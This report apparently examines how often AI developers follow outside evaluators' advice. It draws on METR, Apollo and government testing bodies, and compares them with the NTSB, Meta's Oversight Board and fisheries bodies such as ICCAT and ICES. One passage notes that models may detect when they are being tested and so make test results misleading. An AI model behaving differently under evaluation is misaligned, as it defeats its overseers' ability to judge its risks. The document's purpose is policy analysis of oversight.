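Developers decide much of what outsiders learn about the advice they receive. The public knows about Apollo's warning because Anthropic put it in a system card. A less open company might have said only that an outside group had tested the model. Counting publicly known refusals to follow advice could therefore make the most candid developers look the worst, and developers that never ask for outside advice would have none.

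Contracts can also restrict what evaluators publish. METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests under a nondisclosure agreement and had to show OpenAI its account before publishing it. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's two 2026 reviews. It didn't use the veto, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a review that never appeared would at least have aroused suspicion. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive information.

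Advice that an evaluator softened or never gave is even harder to detect. Suppose an evaluator has 18 recommendations that are easy to carry out and two that are hard, and the developer accepts only the easy ones, for an acceptance rate of 90%. If the evaluator expects this and leaves out the hard ones, the rate rises to 100%, although the developer is no more willing to take advice. Evaluators who depend on developers for access and future contracts have a reason to do this. Nobody has shown that METR or Apollo did, and both have published criticism that developers would probably have preferred to avoid.

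The developer can get the same result by limiting the evaluator's task. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release gpt-oss, so recommending a delay was outside the terms of the review. With a narrow task, METR could concentrate on a subject it understood and finish in time to be useful. But outsiders cannot tell from a high acceptance rate in such a review how OpenAI would respond to advice against a release.

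### What would show the true rate

Measuring how often developers follow advice would require a complete list of recommendations, including private ones. Evaluators could send each recommendation to an independent body on the day they give it to the developer. Each entry on the list would include the model version, the urgency of the recommendation and the delay it would probably cause. The developer would later add what it did and why. If some entries were too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, the body could still publish separate totals for advice that would cause short delays and advice that would cause long ones.

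Evaluators would also need to deposit their early drafts, so that the independent body could see whether recommendations that were expensive to follow disappeared before the final version. The drafts would not include advice that an evaluator never wrote down, but confidential interviews with staff might reveal some of it.

Even ten refusals in a row would not show that a developer would never accept an expensive recommendation. A developer that accepted 26% of such advice would still refuse ten in a row about one time in twenty, assuming that the decisions were independent. One that accepted about 10% would refuse 30 in a row about as often. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 is only one case, and it was not clearly refused.

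Even a complete list would not measure the evaluator's influence, because the developer might have planned to do the same thing anyway. To check this, the independent body could ask the developer for its release date and planned safeguards before the evaluator reports, then compare them with what the developer does afterwards. If a company planned to release a model on 1 October but instead spent six weeks fixing a fault that the evaluator found in September, the advice probably made a difference.

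## Arrangements that make advice harder to refuse

A government can make advice harder to refuse without letting the advisers decide. It can require decision-makers to respond to the advice, set in advance what a particular finding will lead to, guarantee the advisers access to evidence, let them publish, or protect their jobs and budgets. Advisers on transport accidents, social media, fisheries and vaccines have worked under one or more of these arrangements, and for most of these groups someone has counted how often decision-makers follow the advice. AI laws include parts of several of these arrangements, but they mostly give powers to officials and duties to companies, and have few provisions about evaluators.

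### A duty to answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent them. It cannot make anyone adopt its recommendations, but some recipients must reply. One is a federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, according to its *NTSB Safety Recommendations*. Federal law gives the regulator's parent, the Department of Transportation, 90 days to answer in writing and requires reasons for any refusal.

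The NTSB then grades the reply and can mark the recommendation as open with an acceptable response, an acceptable alternative, or an unacceptable response. The best grade in NTSB's *Status Explanation* is for recipients that do more than the board asked. The board follows each recommendation until it closes the file, which usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. A regulator that replies but does nothing can therefore stay on a public list of unacceptable responses.

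By the board's own count, recipients accept about four-fifths of its recommendations. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, and the rate never moved by more than 0.4 points from one year to the next. Rates calculated separately for each year would probably vary more than that by chance, so these look like running totals, which would hide a bad year. The figures also cover companies and state governments, which don't have to reply, together with recipients that do. If companies and state governments accepted advice just as often, the duty to reply would explain little of the board's success.

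Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up a similar arrangement for itself. Its Oversight Board, a group of academics, journalists and other public figures, began work in 2020 and reviews disputed decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta must follow the board's rulings on those posts but can reject its recommendations on general policies, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. Meta has kept the final say over its policies, which apply to billions of users and matter much more to the company than a single post.

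The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and reports that Meta had carried out, was working on, or said it already followed 74% of them. This is a generous measure, because a company that replies "we already do this" has not changed anything.

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. An appendix from Meta gives the status of 89 of them:

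| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 |

Meta had completed only 24% of these recommendations. It presumably dealt with many of the other 237 earlier, so its overall completion rate may be higher. It had completed half of the recommendations on transparency but only 6 of the 43 on policy. Policies may be harder to change, or the board may have made those recommendations more recently.

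Some of the board's advice has had visible effects. Meta now tells more users when it has restricted their posts after a government complained that the posts broke local law. Turner credits the board's guidance for the change and reports that notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year.

An organization required only to respond to advice can easily do so with words alone. When OpenAI would not set out its criteria for a "High" danger rating, METR could only ask again. Under a system like the NTSB's, METR could have marked the response unacceptable and kept the question publicly open until OpenAI gave a better answer.

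Nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the US testing centre, as Transformer pointed out when the centre was still called CAISI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted the Great American AI Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to hire an auditor licensed by the centre, but developers could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

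The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the European Commission's AI Office a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but the Act does not oblige it to.

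### A decision rule

The whaling commission never used its Revised Management Procedure to set a quota. The body that manages Atlantic bluefin tuna has used a similar rule since 2022, after many years of ignoring its scientists.

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) usually decides by consensus, and a member can escape a decision by objecting in time, much as in the whaling commission. Its scientists had worried about the tuna of the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean since the early 1990s. ICCAT introduced a total catch limit in 1998, but set it above the scientific advice and did little to enforce it. During the 2000s the scientists recommended between 15,000 and 25,000 tonnes a year, while the fleets probably caught 50,000 or more, according to Fromentin and Rouyer's chapter in *Rebuilding of marine fisheries* (2018), edited by Garcia and Ye. According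 to the conservation group WWF, the limit in 2008 was 28,500 tonnes, and the scientists had advised 15,000.

The fishing industry argued that the scientists were too uncertain to justify a cut in catches of Atlantic bluefin tuna. Environmental groups campaigned for a cut, sometimes exaggerating the danger by talking of extinction. In 2009 Monaco proposed listing the fish under the convention on trade in endangered species, which would have controlled international trade in it. ICCAT then accepted the scientists' advice and set a limit of about 13,000 tonnes for the next three years. Reported catches fell to about 12,000 tonnes in 2011 and 2012, and France's fleet of large net-fishing boats shrank from 36 to 23. The stock recovered faster than the scientists had expected.

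ICCAT made this cut without a decision rule. Fromentin and Rouyer are sure it would not have happened without strong pressure from the campaigners. They favoured a rule to address a later risk, that the estimates might now be too optimistic and governments might raise the catch too far.

The rule that ICCAT adopted in 2022 works as follows, according to ICCAT's *Atlantic bluefin tuna*:

1. Scientists track five measures of abundance on each side of the Atlantic. In the east, two come from fishing boats' catch rates and three from surveys.
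2. The rule converts these measures into a catch limit for each side, which ICCAT has so far set for three years at a time. Scientists had already tested it on simulated tuna populations.
3. Every year the scientists check whether the new measurements are within the range that the simulations predicted. For this they use 48 models of the populations, each run 48 times.
4. If they find "exceptional circumstances", ICCAT may depart from the limit.

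Under the rule, the eastern limit was 40,570 tonnes for 2023 to 2025, and the fleets reported catching 39,247 tonnes in 2023. For 2026 to 2028 the limit rose by 19.3%, to 48,403 tonnes, and the western limit rose by 13%, according to ICCAT (2025). Members have therefore followed the rule while it allowed them to catch more fish. Even then, they needed long talks to agree on the limits and each country's share, and World Fishing's *ICCAT boosts EU bluefin tuna quota* describes last-minute negotiations. A large cut would better test whether members will follow the rule.

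A government can also accept a catch limit but dispute which catches count towards it. The United States planned to count only its commercial catch against its quota for western bluefin tuna and to report recreational catches separately. The European Union objected that the scientists had calculated the limit for all tuna killed by fishing, both commercial and recreational.

The closest AI equivalent is a developer's safety framework, which describes dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards the developer will apply if a model reaches them. The developer writes the rule, usually runs the tests, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can also change the rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The whaling convention's objection procedure had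 a similar effect.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes such promises more binding. The largest developers must publish a framework and follow it, and they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of any material change. New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks from 1 January 2027. But a developer can still write a vague framework and comply with it. ICCAT's rule is harder to get around, because many governments agreed to it and scientists from many countries do the calculation.

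It would be difficult to write an equally precise rule for AI. Biologists know roughly how tuna breed and die, so they could try the rule on simulated populations before anyone relied on it, but nobody can simulate the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Tests may also mislead if models detect that they are being tested. ICCAT's annual check for exceptional circumstances would be worth copying. An AI framework could specify, for example, that a reassuring result does not count if the model identified more than a certain share of the tests as tests.

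### Guaranteed access to evidence

Like the whaling scientists, tuna scientists received false catch reports, but they found a way to estimate the true figures. Between 1998 and 2007 the fleets reported roughly 30,000 to 35,000 tonnes a year. The scientists counted the ships working in the Mediterranean and multiplied by what such ships usually caught. They concluded that the true catch was about 50,000 to 61,000 tonnes.

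The campaign group WWF made a similar calculation. It counted 617 ships fishing for bluefin in the Mediterranean with purse seines, large nets that encircle a school of fish. It estimated that they could catch 54,783 tonnes a year, or about 89 tonnes each. These ships alone could therefore catch almost twice the legal limit, and they would have been hard to hide. AI evaluators have no comparable way to work out from outside what an unreleased model can do.

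ICCAT tightened its controls in 2008, and over the next several years its scientists found no large unreported catches. Countries now send observers to watch the fishing and the farms that fatten live tuna. In 2026 Albania told a meeting that observers would cover all of its operations, including the release of fish from farms (ICCAT, 2026). But ICCAT's scientists know that illegal fishing continues and cannot tell how much, which they describe as a serious obstacle to reliable advice.

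Access to evidence does not ensure that anyone acts on it. ICCAT's scientists and the campaign groups had documented the illegal fishing by 2007, but ICCAT took little action until 2008 and did not follow the advice on catches until 2009. The evidence did make it harder for governments to claim they were keeping to their limits.

Among the AI laws, the EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest right to examine a model. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint members of the scientific panel to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. If the panel needs information, it can ask the Commission to request it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

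These rights belong to the Commission, so the panel depends on officials to use them. The Act does not require developers to wait for an official test before they release a model, and it does not help the British evaluators who lost access in September 2026. But if the White House made a similar request about European tests, a developer would at least have a legal reason to refuse.

American state laws give outsiders less. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours. Officials learn from these reports after something has gone wrong, whereas testing a model is meant to find problems beforehand. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors will need to see a company's records, but they may check only whether it followed its procedures, without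 testing the model. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have the same reason to be gentle as private evaluators do now. Britain has no equivalent law, and ministers have said only that they would consider compulsory testing if it seemed necessary.

Developers object to compulsory access because each person who sees an unreleased model might leak its secrets or weaknesses. Governments can reduce this risk with secure premises and a small number of vetted staff, but those cost money. IFP estimates that the American centre would need $13.7 million a year just to monitor AI and run its evaluations, and another $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards. The first amount alone is more than Congress now gives the centre in total. A legal right to examine every new model would be of limited use if the centre could not afford the work.

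### The right to publish

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, publishes advice every year on how much fleets can safely catch from the main fish stocks of the north-east Atlantic. Ministers from EU member states then negotiate in private for about three days and set the legal limits. Since both the advice and the limits are public, anyone can compare them.

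In *Landing the blame*, Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016) collected about 3,000 decisions on catch limits from 2001 to 2015 and could compare roughly half of them with ICES advice. They subtracted the advised catch from each limit, counting the difference as zero when ministers set the limit at or below the advice. By this measure, the limits averaged 20% above the advice, an excess of 471,490 tonnes a year.

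Throughout the period, ministers exceeded the advice in about seven decisions out of ten, but the total excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015. Counting only how often ministers followed the advice would have shown no improvement, although they were following it much more closely. A similar count for AI could miss a developer's partial response to advice, such as delaying a model for two weeks when evaluators wanted three.

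ICES was already publishing its advice when the excess was 33%, so publication alone does not explain the fall. The EU reformed its fisheries law in 2002 and again in 2013, when it set deadlines for ending overfishing. Some stocks had also begun to recover, and larger stocks make the advice easier to follow.

Publication did allow outsiders to assign blame. The New Economics Foundation's *Landing the blame* named ministers and listed how far above the advice the 2020 limits they obtained were. Britain's George Eustice obtained an excess of 12,207 tonnes, or 2.1%. The think tank found that the year's north-east Atlantic limits were 4% too high on average, compared with 10% the year before. But it could not report what any minister had argued for in the negotiations. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister whom Carpenter and colleagues quote, thought such arguments were "not about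 conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

The British government now pays for a similar comparison of its own record. Gilmour and Bell (2026), in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, examined 79 limits that Britain had agreed with the EU, Norway and other countries for 2026. They judged 31 to be in line with the advice, up from 26 in 2021 but down from 36 in 2024 and 2025. They judged 46 not to be in line and could not score the other two. Under their strict test, some limits fail because fleets as a whole have repeatedly caught more than ICES advised.

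Governments were much less likely to follow precautionary advice. Where scientists had enough data to estimate the best rate of fishing, governments set 28 of 59 limits in line with the advice. Where the data were poor and ICES gave precautionary advice instead, they did so for only 3 of 20. Heazle noticed that whaling governments also treated doubt as a reason to go on hunting. AI evaluators often have to give precautionary advice too, because their tests cannot show everything a model can do.

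Governments also follow advice less when they share the stock. The European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree on fishing opportunities for 2026* (2025) reports that ministers followed the advice for 81% of the limits on Atlantic stocks that the EU manages alone. That figure excludes more than 100 limits that the EU negotiates with other countries. In November 2025 most members of the regional fisheries commission opposed an EU proposal to follow the ICES advice on mackerel, a shared stock, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). A month later they still had no agreed limit for 2026. The 81% and the British figures come from different methods, so the gap between them is only a rough guide, but it is what one would expect if each government fears that others will catch the fish it spares.

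Publishing advice also exposes the advisers to criticism. In 2025 Rainer Froese and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that ICES had advised catches that were too high. They said the Commission often proposed even higher catches and ministers usually agreed or raised them further, a process they called the "overfishing ratchet" (GEOMAR's *Why Europe's fisheries management needs a rethink*). If they are right, a minister could follow the advice exactly and still allow overfishing. They want a new institution, as independent as a central bank, to set catch limits, according to their announcement on idw, a German science news service.

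In *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?*, Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf (2025) defend ICES. They work at German fisheries institutes and so belong to the system that Froese criticises. They report that for 63 stocks the forecast size of the breeding population differed from the later estimate by 3% on average. This suggests little general bias, but if the average includes errors in both directions, it could hide large errors for particular stocks. They also point out that the share of overfished stocks in the EU's north Atlantic waters fell from almost 75% in 2004 to about 20% in 2023.

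Critics call Froese's proposed institution undemocratic, because nobody elects scientists and some of the choices are not scientific. Biology cannot determine whether people should prefer a Baltic full of sprat or full of cod, or how many fishing businesses should survive while a stock recovers. The same objection applies to giving AI evaluators control over releases, but not to letting them publish their findings, which leaves the decision with ministers and gives voters a way to judge it.

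AI evaluators have a much weaker right to publish. AISI publishes some findings, its American counterpart has stopped doing so, and private evaluators need the developer's consent. SB 53 requires the largest developers, when they release a new model, to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't give those evaluators a right to publish their own version.

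In August 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The report will help governments that lack their own experts, but because it won't prescribe anything, it will be hard to tell whether anyone has followed it. Carpenter and colleagues could measure how far ministers' catch limits exceeded ICES's advice because ICES had given a number of tonnes for each stock.

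Developers might share less with evaluators who are free to publish. Fisheries scientists who advise through ICES face less of this risk because the law requires fleets to report their catches. A right to publish would therefore be safer for AI evaluators if they also had a legal right of access and if a third party could decide which details were too dangerous to publish.

### Protected appointments and money

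ICES operates under an international convention, and no single government can close it or choose its staff. Other scientists review its work before it gives advice, and Zimmermann and colleagues report that the drafters always include people from countries with no fishing interest in the area. American, Icelandic and Irish researchers regularly join the Baltic group, for example. These protections allowed ICES to keep publishing figures that ministers found inconvenient, though the record from 2001 to 2015 shows that they did not make ministers follow its advice.

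Once the American government adopted a vaccine recommendation from its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, most health insurers had to pay for the vaccine. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and appointed others. The legal consequences of the committee's advice made control of it more valuable, so people who want evaluators to stay out of decisions could cite this case. But Kennedy could replace all the members at once only because they had no secure tenure. This would have been harder if they had served fixed terms and could be removed only for misconduct.

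The American AI testing centre has neither legal force nor protection. Transformer reports that people attributed Collin Burns's removal as director partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In late June 2026 a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's role into law and order a study of moving it out of NIST. The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, while the Obernolte–Trahan draft would authorise $100 million. Neither sum would be guaranteed, because Congress decides each year how much of an authorised amount to provide.

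The administration requested $27 million for 2027, close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal version of the centre would need to run basic evaluations. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does.

The EU's scientific panel has some protection from industry, since its members must be independent of AI providers. It has less protection from the Commission, which selects the experts and decides how to respond to their alerts. An official who expects alerts to cause trouble might prefer candidates who seem unlikely to send them.

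*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested giving governments some control over the panel's text as well as its appointments. It proposed a committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government, overseen by a council of 40 states that would approve the experts and the annual report. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, and two-thirds of the states could rewrite a passage. Morse, Trager and Lall hoped that governments would take more notice of a report they had approved, and that voting would be faster than the consensus that the UN's climate panel requires.

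Under this plan, 27 governments could have removed a finding that all the experts supported. The footnotes would have been a safer concession, because readers could see both the finding and the objection. The General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts instead of the council. It appoints them from a list that the Secretary-General recommends, and they serve in a personal capacity.

Protecting advisers from dismissal can also keep mistaken advisers in place for a long time. The whaling scientists badly underestimated the number of bowhead whales in 1977, and a government might reasonably want new advisers after a mistake like that. Terms that end in different years are a compromise, because they let an elected government change a committee's membership gradually but not replace everyone the week after an unwelcome report.

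### Easier problems

The NTSB's acceptance rate of about 80% is better than the whaling commission's record, but the two bodies gave advice on very different problems. Airlines lose money and customers when aircraft crash, so they mostly want what the investigators want, while the owners of Antarctic fleets made their money from killing whales.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that everyone accepts 90% of the recommendations that are cheap to carry out and 30% of the expensive ones, and that a duty to answer doesn't change either rate.

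| Adviser | Cheap recommendations | Expensive recommendations | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a right to an answer | 80 | 20 | 78% |
| Has no such right | 20 | 80 | 42% |

The adviser with a right to an answer appears almost twice as successful, only because most of its advice is cheap.

Fisheries provide evidence that governments follow advice less closely when it calls for larger changes. Carpenter and colleagues cite an earlier study finding that between 1984 and 1992 ministers complied well only when the advice called for small changes. In their own data, the countries ICES asked to make the largest cuts tended to get limits furthest above the advice. Spain and Portugal faced the biggest cuts and got limits 37% above the advice. The size of the advised change statistically accounted for 56% of the variation between countries. The same scientists advised all of these countries and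 published the advice in the same way, so the advisory arrangement cannot explain the differences.

Decision-makers may also adopt an arrangement because they already expect to like the advice. This may be true of ICCAT, which accepted a rule for bluefin after the stock had recovered and catches were rising, and of Meta, which let its board make binding rulings only on individual posts. To isolate the effect of an arrangement, one would have to compare how the same decision-maker responded to advice that demanded similar sacrifices before and after the arrangement began. Illinois could provide such a comparison for AI if developers and evaluators start recording their recommendations before the audits begin in 2028.
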